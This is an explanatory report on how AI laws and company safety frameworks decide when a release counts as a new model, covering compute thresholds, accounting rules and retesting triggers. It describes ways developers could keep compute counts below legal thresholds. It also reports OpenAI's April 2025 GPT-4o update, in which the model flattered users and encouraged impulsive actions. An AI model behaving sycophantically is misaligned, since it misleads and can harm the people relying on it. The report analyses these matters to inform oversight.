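# What counts as a new AI model under safety commitments and laws

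## Why does it matter whether a release counts as a new model?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must follow a growing number of safety rules. Some are laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. Others are safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies commit to test their own models for severe risks and to limit those risks. Many duties under both apply when a developer makes or releases a new model, and some apply again when somebody changes an existing one. Both events are hard to define, because a company can release many versions of what it calls one model, or sell one model under two names. How one counts models can determine whether anybody has to run a test or publish a report.

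Part of the trouble is that the word "model" is itself unclear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched academic papers, laws, standards and policy documents and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which describe a model only as a component of a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the layout of the network), while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, draw a similar distinction, in which GPT-4o is a model and ChatGPT running GPT-4o is a system. This distinction doesn't settle how much the parameters can change before the result is a different model.

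### How a model comes to be

The parameters, or model weights, are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Developers set them in two stages. In the first and usually the largest, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of "I really like chocolate", where the model is given the first three words and scored on how much probability it assigned to the fourth. Averaging the scores from many such predictions gives the pre-training loss, where lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used in training.

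Post-training then changes the same weights further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the pre-trained base model on good answers written by people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this is the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

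Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout both stages. A checkpoint becomes "the model" only because the developer picks it for release. Developers sometimes run tests on other checkpoints, as Anthropic did for some of its bioweapons evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Companies often sell a released checkpoint as a snapshot with a date in its name, so that customers can keep using the same weights. The snapshot behind an undated name may change from one month to the next.

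The company builds a product around the weights by writing standing instructions (the system prompt), connecting tools such as web search, adding filters, and setting how much computation the model may use while answering (inference compute). It can change any of these in an afternoon without changing the weights.

### One run, many releases

Pre-training is expensive and post-training is cheaper to repeat, so developers have good reason to base several releases on one pre-training run. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and shipped five major updates to it over the next year. Each involved new post-training, but all kept the same name. GPT-3 was already a family of eight models when OpenAI first described it, with sizes spread over three orders of magnitude. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for a government register of models, counts at least fifty models since then that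 could be classed as GPT-3.

Later training can change a model a great deal while leaving its base almost unchanged. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published loss figures for several models alongside their scores on a capability index, and the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of them. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses of about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902 and scored 127, 142.5 and 149. We would expect losses this close if each trio shared a pre-training run, but they do not prove it, because separate runs can end at the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137.

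These figures seem to conflict with the view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that methods other than pre-training are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that pre-training creates, but both can be true. Harnessing that moves a model from 127 to 149 is still relevant to safety rules.

A single name can also cover several sets of weights at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which records the release's safety tests, lists a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller versions of each, and a router that sends each question to one of them. It also lists gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the reasoning model with more computation running in parallel. On its page for *GPT-6 Astra*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counts the September 2026 release as five models, with labels that include Low and Max, and reports that their cost per task varies by a factor of up to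 4.4.

There is no natural boundary between one model and the next. Engineers can count each pre-training run, checkpoint, product or brand as a separate model, and each choice suits some purpose.

### What depends on the boundary

Whether a release counts as a new model can determine whether it gets a full safety assessment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them set out when evaluations should take place. Under the Google DeepMind policy that METR quotes, the company assesses risk before the first external deployment of a new frontier model (one of the most capable models). It assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The same checkpoint would therefore get an automatic assessment as a new model but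 only a conditional one as a later version.

Safeguards depend on test results. Nine of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to hold back a model whose dangerous abilities exceed its safeguards, but a company that never tests a changed model will not find out that this commitment applies. What a company publishes also depends on what counts as a new model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it describes its safety testing in public system cards for "big new launches", which left out the GPT-4o updates. California's law requires a public report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission of a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, so the number of notices depends on what counts as a separate model.

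A rule can treat too many changes as new models. Casper and colleagues point out that two models that differ only by a little fine-tuning on the same base will often, but not always, behave alike, and putting both through every requirement may be impractical and redundant. *AI Model Registries* adds that a separate entry for each iteration would burden both developers and the officials who run the register. Such a rule can also reduce safety, because if every change of weights required weeks of testing, a developer might leave a faulty model running while the corrected version was tested.

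If too few changes count as new, by contrast, old test results are still applied to a model that has since changed. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuned models that companies periodically retrain, says that "one checkpoint does not describe the next version". Small changes can also add up, even if each is too minor to count as a trigger (a condition that makes a test, report or safeguard due). Developers also have a motive to keep the count low. *AI Model Registries* warns that if a register allowed one entry per family of models, companies would be tempted to put everything they make into a single family.

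OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a seemingly minor change can cause problems. The update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25, began reversing it three days later, and afterwards concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

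The case gives only limited support for a broad definition of "new". The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks before launch, which included safety evaluations, a trial with a small number of users and hands-on sessions with expert testers. Some of those testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery. A rule that classed the update as a new model would have caught the fault only if it had also required a test for flattery. The episode does show that a developer's judgment of a change's size can be a poor guide to its effects.

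### Four ways to tell models apart

Sorting by **origin** treats everything from the same pre-training run as one model, whatever its brand name. The developer's records can show which run a model came from. *AI Model Registries* draws a comparison with drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration allows a single registration for medicines that have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose strength. But a shared pre-training run predicts what an AI model will do less reliably than a shared active ingredient predicts the effect of a pill. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates that, among models with downloadable weights, capability scores at a fixed base-model quality rose 52% as fast as the best scores (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Base models of equal quality may come from different runs, and Ivanov is unsure whether the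 result applies to closed models. If it does, a test based only on origin would miss much of the progress.

Sorting by **input** means measuring how much compute the developer has added. Lawmakers can set a threshold in advance, as they have to decide which models fall under the AI Act and some state laws, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. *AI Model Registries* proposes a relative threshold, with a full new registration required when a model exceeds the largest in its family by, for example, 20% in size, training compute or data. These measures are useful only to the extent that compute tracks ability. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were already turning from larger pre-training runs to longer reasoning when a model answers, which a count of pre-training compute leaves out. If the count exempts some activities,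 a developer can also shift work into them.

Sorting by **capability** means looking at what the changed model can do that the old one could not. This is the closest match to the risk the rules are meant to control, but it is circular: somebody must test the model to learn whether it needs testing. Companies get around this with quick preliminary tests, but these miss abilities that only a thorough effort would bring out. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

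The last method uses the **name or release date**, and it is the only one of the four that outsiders can usually apply without the developer's help. Researchers often rely on it. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by AI models, assembled 44 versions from six families using the identifiers and dates in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The method's weakness is that the seller chooses the name. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes that the identifier should change whenever the underlying model changes, and that a fine-tuned system should carry a new identifier that links back to the original.

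### An invented example

The four methods can give different answers about the same release. For example, suppose a developer releases a model called Alder, and five more releases follow, some of them derived from Alder.

| Release | What happens | Training compute for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, the base release | Pre-training, then post-training | 6×10^25 + 1.5×10^25 = 7.5×10^25 FLOP |
| 1. Update | The same developer trains Alder further and keeps the name | 3×10^25 FLOP |
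| 2. Outside fine-tune | Another company trains Alder's weights on a smaller set of data | 10^22 FLOP |
| 3. Distilled model | A small model learns from Alder's outputs | 2×10^24 FLOP |
| 4. Agent product | Alder's weights, unchanged, get tools, 20 times the inference compute and a new name | None |
| 5. Successor | A fresh run uses algorithms twice as efficient | 1.5×10^26 FLOP |

The scale is realistic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

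The update adds 40% to Alder's training compute, bringing the total to 1.05×10^26 FLOP. The outside fine-tune adds about 1/7,500 of Alder's training compute. The distilled model's own training used less than 3% as much compute as Alder's, but its total rises to 7.7×10^25 FLOP if one also counts the training of Alder, whose outputs it learned from. The successor uses twice Alder's training compute, and its algorithms get twice as much out of each operation. Its effective compute (training compute adjusted for such improvements) is therefore 3×10^26 FLOP relative to Alder's algorithms, four times Alder's.

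## How much training compute brings a model under the rules?

The question of whether a changed model is new matters legally only if the model falls under the rules at all, and the main AI laws settle that largely by counting arithmetic. A FLOP count is a total, not a speed. For a large language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Suppose that Alder, the invented model, has 200 billion active parameters, and that its developer pre-trains it on 50 trillion tokens. (Many large models use only part of their network for any one token, and the active parameters are the ones in that part.) The pre-training run then comes to:

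6 × (2×10^11) × (5×10^13) = 6×10^25 FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula and a second method based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia H100 chips, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes they reach 50% of it. At that rate, Alder's pre-training would take 20,000 chips about ten weeks.

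Developers may use either method, or another, if they judge the result accurate to within 30%. That margin is wide near a threshold, since a model reported at 8×10^24 FLOP could actually have used 1.04×10^25. The count also doesn't reflect how efficiently the developer used the operations. Alder's successor has algorithms twice as efficient, but its total is still 1.5×10^26 FLOP. Some companies' own policies would adjust for the difference by using effective compute.

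### The thresholds

The lowest European threshold is 10^23 FLOP. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose, and so subject to duties on documentation and copyright, if its training compute exceeds this figure and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission based the number on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training had taken between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP. *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models under the AI Act* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, reports that the consultation draft had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were non-commercial research projects. The criterion is only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

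The second European threshold, 10^25 FLOP, matters more for safety. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has exceeded the threshold or will exceed it. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. Alder's developer would therefore have to notify the Commission before it had a model to test. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable.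 What's going to change?* (2026).

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it can't rely on its safeguards to do so. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California's threshold is ten times higher and works as a definition, with no such exceptions in either direction. Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general and adaptable one) trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the law's requirements apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A smaller developer still has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model.

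New York's amended law uses the same definition. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, along with any model distilled from one of them. Legislators dropped the cost and distillation tests in 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

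The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than that number of operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State legislators kept the number and much of the wording, including the phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

### What goes into the total

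The executive order applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and left open whether later fine-tuning counted. Later laws are clearer.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | What the developer adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | An indication that basic duties apply | Compute that directly changes the weights |
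| EU, model with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption that safety duties apply | In general, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities |
| California; New York from 2027 | 10^26 operations | The model is a frontier model | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Training, with no rule on fine-tuning |

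The AI Act's preamble counts toward the 10^25 threshold the compute used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic (machine-written) data. According to the European Commission, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it builds a model by merging other models' weights, it adds the compute used to produce those weights. It may leave out safety testing, exploratory research that only informed its engineers, and the training of separate reward models or of a teacher model used in distillation.

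The Commission keeps counting training compute after a model's release, although the preamble's phrase "prior to deployment" might suggest that the count stops there. Developers who start below 10^25 FLOP are told to track their total throughout the model's life and to notify the Commission if later training takes the model over that threshold.

California's law explicitly counts later training but is less detailed. The total must cover the compute used in the first training run as well as in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" by which the developer later changes an earlier foundation model. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule. Neither text mentions synthetic data, discarded experiments or a margin of error.

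### How an update can cross the line

Alder launches at 7.5×10^25 FLOP, far above the European threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold for frontier models. The later update adds 3×10^25, for a total of 1.05×10^26. Because California counts cumulative compute, the updated Alder is a frontier model there, even though its name hasn't changed. No single stage of its training reached 10^26, so a rule that counted only the largest run would not have covered it.

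Senate Bill 1047, the vetoed predecessor to California's law, would not have covered Alder's update either. The bill covered a fine-tune only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and started from a model that was already covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Alder's update used exactly 3×10^25 operations, but the original model, at 7.5×10^25, was not covered.

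The updated model exceeds the Californian threshold by only 5%, however, so its status depends on how the developer counts compute. In reinforcement learning, the model writes large numbers of trial answers, many of which the developer may discard. If the developer left out a sixth of the update's compute, arguing that it produced nothing useful, the total would fall to exactly 10^26, which is not "greater than" the threshold. The European guidelines would disallow most of that exclusion because they count discarded samples, but whether the Californian text counts them is open to argument.

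### Four ways around a compute threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that let a developer build a more capable model with less compute counted toward the threshold. The paper predates California's law and the Commission's guidelines, and some of the loopholes have since narrowed.

Fine-tuning was the simplest way to avoid a compute threshold. A developer could take a model below the threshold and train it further, and if the law applied to each stage separately, neither would exceed the threshold even if the total did. Pistillo and Villalobos didn't want to count all fine-tuning, because most of it uses very little compute and regulators would have to track tens of thousands of models. They proposed counting fine-tuning once its compute exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one step or several.

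The 15% is calculated from an earlier study of how test loss falls as compute rises. Loss in that study varied by about 1% by chance, so a drop of about 2% was needed to be confident that a model had really improved. Loss was roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15, so a 2% drop takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%. Alder's update, at 40%, would count, but the outside company's fine-tune, at about 0.013%, would not.

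This is a reasonable way to find the smallest detectable improvement from more pre-training, but it works poorly for post-training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. OpenAI's o3 likewise scored far higher than GPT-4o, though the two had almost the same pre-training loss. California's rule of counting all fine-tuning avoids this problem but requires more bookkeeping.

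**Model reuse** means using an old model to help train a new one, as in distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to about tenfold. They suggest either covering every model whose teacher was above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for models trained this way, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The tenfold estimate looks high for distillation. It is based partly on how much smaller the student models were than their teachers, and a small student doesn't always match its teacher. In the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models equalled ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

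**Model expansion** means adding untrained parameters to a trained network and continuing to train it, so that the larger model doesn't have to learn everything again. Published experiments found that this reduced training compute by 20% to 76%, though many used models that are very small by current standards. The proposed remedy is again a lower threshold, of 5×10^24 FLOP in the EU or 2×10^24 on the most cautious assumption. The Commission's guidelines now require a developer to count the compute used to produce any weights it starts from. This stops developers from splitting their compute into two smaller totals, but they still benefit from the compute that expansion actually saves.

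The European and American counts exclude inference compute entirely. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the standard amount of computation per answer can replace about 100 times more training compute. In mathematics and coding, where a system can generate many attempts and keep one that works, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. They would convert the extra inference into its training equivalent and add it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times the standard level would then count as 10^26 FLOP.

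That conversion would be hard to administer because the rate varies by task and the same weights may run at different settings for different customers. Pistillo and Villalobos also thought that the cost of each answer might discourage developers from exploiting the gap. Companies sell long reasoning as a product despite that cost, though they have good commercial reasons to do so regardless of what the law counts.

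### Rules that are harder to game

Where Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the thresholds, Casper and colleagues concentrate on the accounting. They propose seven principles:

- count all the compute and money that a project actually used, including abandoned branches and teacher models
- leave out resources that others have released openly and free of charge
- leave out work done only to reduce risks to society
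- accept reasonable estimates
- require itemized reports that an auditor can check
- set separate triggers for compute and cost
- update thresholds and standards regularly, for example every three or six months

Casper and colleagues worry mainly that a narrow count would lead developers to move work into exempt activities. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but the figure left out the training of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. The exemption for open resources could create a similar loophole. If Alder's developer published the pre-trained weights and then treated them as a free resource, it could report 1.5×10^25 FLOP instead of 7.5×10^25. Casper and colleagues would therefore still count anything the same developer had released recently, perhaps within the previous six months.

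Current law only partly follows these principles. The Commission accepts estimates and asks developers to document their assumptions, but it exempts failed experiments and teacher models, which Casper and colleagues would count. It also exempts recomputation, where chips repeat a calculation to save memory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended that exemption, and Casper and colleagues objected to it.

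Neither the EU nor California exempts fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so such training could push a model over a threshold. An exemption would remove this disincentive to safety training, but somebody would have to decide which training improves safety without also making the model more capable. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exemption in its report.

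SB 1047 and the first version of New York's legislation covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both a cost threshold and a compute threshold, so a developer could escape by staying under either one. Casper and colleagues would make exceeding either threshold sufficient. A project built on expensive human-written data could then qualify by its cost, and one built on cheap machine-written data could qualify by its compute.

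### How good a filter is compute?

Defenders of compute thresholds, among them Heim and Koessler, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that training compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Developers can estimate compute by multiplying a few figures from a training plan, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities requires skilled testers and a finished or nearly finished model. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but prefers it for now because it combines model size and data in one number. Compute doesn't have to measure danger accurately if the threshold is used only to select which models to test for it.

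The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a weaker version of this defense. GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) pre-training loss than o1 but a lower capability score, and Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models points the same way. This suggests that pre-training compute no longer predicts capability closely. Neither comparison includes total training compute, so neither tests the legal thresholds directly. Some of the capability gains presumably came from reinforcement learning, which the cumulative counts include. The evidence is therefore strongest against a rule that counts only pre-training compute. It gives no reason to be less concerned about inference compute, which no current threshold covers.

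There is also reason to doubt that 10^26 marks the frontier. According to Sam McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below it in any single training run. But some of these are presumably smaller, cheaper models that nobody would call frontier, and California adds several stages of training together, so a model below 10^26 on McCandlish's measure can still exceed it under the law. Still, a leading developer's models appear to be close enough to the threshold for the counting rules to matter.

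The European threshold has the opposite problem. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a count of about 20 models that had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would pass it in the coming months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Article 51 as consolidated on July 27, 2026 still has 10^25. As more ordinary models cross the threshold, the Commission will receive more notices from developers who can plausibly argue that their model is no longer among the most advanced.

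Whether an update should raise or lower the threshold depends on which models it is meant to cover. A threshold for only the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, while one for any model above a fixed level of danger should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. The AI Act is closer to the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. So is California's law, although the state's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

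California's Department of Technology must deliver its first annual review of the definition by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favor compute over capability scores, at least for a first filter. The department can only make recommendations to the Legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators removed two provisions from an earlier version of the bill to meet opponents' concerns: one that covered some models below the compute threshold, and one that let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

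## How do companies decide when to test a model again?

Compute thresholds determine which models a law covers, but not when a developer should repeat its safety tests on a model it has changed. AI companies had to decide this for themselves before any of these laws took effect. Under their first safety frameworks, a company would test again once a model had grown by a set factor, or after a set number of months. The largest developers have since replaced most of these numbers with judgments about whether a model has become much more capable.

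### The first triggers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed the company to a full round of tests each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning and other post-training. In October 2024 the company lengthened the three-month interval to six months, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

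Other companies chose different thresholds for retesting. OpenAI adopted its first framework in December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. It reportedly planned new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, reportedly aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

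Effective compute combines two sources of progress:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is relative to a reference model. If new algorithms need half as many operations to reach the same result, their efficiency is 2. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold.

For the invented Alder models, with the base release as the reference, the figures are:

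| Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency | Effective compute (FLOP) | Multiple of base release | Multiple of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base release | 7.5×10^25 | 1 | 7.5×10^25 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Update | 1.05×10^26 | 1 | 1.05×10^26 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Successor | 1.5×10^26 | 2 | 3×10^26 | 4 | 2.9 |

Under a fourfold trigger, whether the successor needs testing depends on which model the developer last tested in full. If that was the base release, effective compute has grown exactly fourfold and a test is due. If the developer also fully tested the update, effective compute has grown only 2.9-fold since then, so compute alone would not make a test due, even though the successor comes from a fresh pre-training run. OpenAI's twofold trigger would require a test in both cases, and Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger would not require one in either.

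Developers still have a good reason to measure from the last full test. If each update adds 40%, the fourth is 3.8 times the base release and the fifth is 5.4 times, so the fifth requires a new test. A developer that compared each update only with the previous one would find a 40% increase every time and never have to test.

A small change in the efficiency estimate can also change the result. If the developer's researchers estimated that the successor's algorithms were 1.9 times as efficient rather than twice, the growth since the base release would be 3.8-fold and no test would be due. Outsiders could seldom check this estimate, because companies rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, let alone the efficiency of their algorithms.

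Effective compute also doesn't measure the results of post-training well. For example, a measure based on pre-training loss would have shown little growth from GPT-4o to o3. This is presumably why Anthropic and Google DeepMind added time limits, which probably mattered more than the multiples. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, effective compute takes about 7.6 months to grow fourfold and 9.8 months to grow sixfold, so Anthropic's six-month limit and Google DeepMind's three-month limit would both have run out first.

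### A deadline missed by three days

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several lapses. Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. The company said the delay let its teams improve their elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities, and led to better evaluations.

Some other lapses look more serious than a three-day delay. Certain evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. Without these techniques, a model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely and judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk.

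Another lapse called the fourfold trigger itself into question. The original policy paired the trigger with a sixfold buffer: tests should give a warning while a model was still six times short of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that just passed could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be 1.5 times short. But Anthropic had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and it admitted that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Without a reliable buffer, there is no clear reason to test again at four times the effective compute rather than at three or eight.

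Anthropic concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the three-month cycle had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. That concern was probably the main reason for doubling the interval, since a short grace period would have covered a deadline missed by three days.

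The fourfold trigger and the six-month limit lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic did not explain in the changelog why it dropped the fourfold figure. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning allowed the company to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Any trigger based on compute, such as a doubling, could miss those improvements. However, OpenAI gave this as a reason for using more automated tests, not specifically for abandoning the doubling rule.

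### Anthropic: a schedule and a comparison

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released to the public and some it uses only internally, and includes test results, safeguards and an overall risk assessment. The reports therefore cover small updates without anyone having to decide whether each one is a new model. Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together, but it must justify the grouping.

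Each Anthropic report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released an update the day after that date and published its next report six months after the previous one, the update could be in use for about seven months before a report had to cover it.

Larger improvements require an earlier risk analysis. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model it judges to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed publicly. Those risks come from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and, in high-stakes settings, misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend). The policy gives no number for "significantly".

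The baseline for this comparison can move quickly, because it includes any model with a public analysis in its system card. Suppose a developer with the same policy released five models in four months, each slightly better than the last and with a short risk analysis in its system card. The fifth could be far more capable than the first without being significantly more capable than the fourth. The developer would not have to do a separate analysis for any of them, although the next Risk Report would have to cover whichever of the five were still in use. Under the old policy, the comparison was with the last model to receive a comprehensive assessment.

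Anthropic itself decides whether a model is significantly more capable. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures. The reviewer could find that a report was late, or that nobody had compared a new model with earlier ones. But the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might not challenge a comparison with the wrong result.

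Outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps to its schedule. It published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and had to publish the next scheduled one by August, the month on the cover of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders have no comparable way to check the judgment about capability, although they can run their own tests on the released models and look for a large jump.

### Google: two conditions for a later version

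Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, explicitly treats two versions as one model when most of their underlying abilities come from a single "foundational training run". Under this definition, Alder's update would be a later version of Alder. The successor would be a new model and, if it was among the developer's most capable, would need a full assessment before its first release outside the company, whether its effective compute was four times or 2.9 times that of the last model tested.

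In the full assessment, which Google calls a critical capability assessment, the company tests how close a model is to levels of ability that could lead to severe harm. A later version needs another one only if it meets two conditions:

- It has meaningful new capabilities, or its performance has materially increased.
- Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

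The earlier version that METR quoted had only the first condition.

To apply the test, Google examines checkpoints when a post-training run ends. It considers each checkpoint's origin and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. It compares these with those of the last fully assessed checkpoint, so small gains can add up. If the gains are material, Google may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model remains below the levels of concern.

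The second condition saves work when an improvement has little to do with severe risks. If an update made Alder much better at translating novels, for example, a new round of bioweapons tests would probably be wasted. However, Google must judge whether a gain is dangerous before it runs the tests designed to measure the danger. The lighter tests reduce this problem, but they are optional under the framework.

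Google also keeps a safety buffer. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the most serious capability levels, in case a model reaches one of those levels before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may lower the thresholds or test more often. This approach avoids a fixed multiple such as Anthropic's six, but it depends on how well Google forecasts its models' improvement between assessments.

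Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if it decides that the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a level of concern. This exception relies on limited access to keep the risk acceptable. That seems reasonable for a handful of testers under supervision, but the framework does not set a maximum number of testers or a time limit.

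The framework assigns decisions about acceptable risk to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it, and does not specify who decides whether a later version needs a full assessment. Outsiders can conclude that an assessment was due when Google releases a new model, but when it updates an existing one, they cannot tell whether the company found no material improvement, found one that it considered harmless, or ran a full assessment and did not publish it. Google does not commit to announcing which of these happened.

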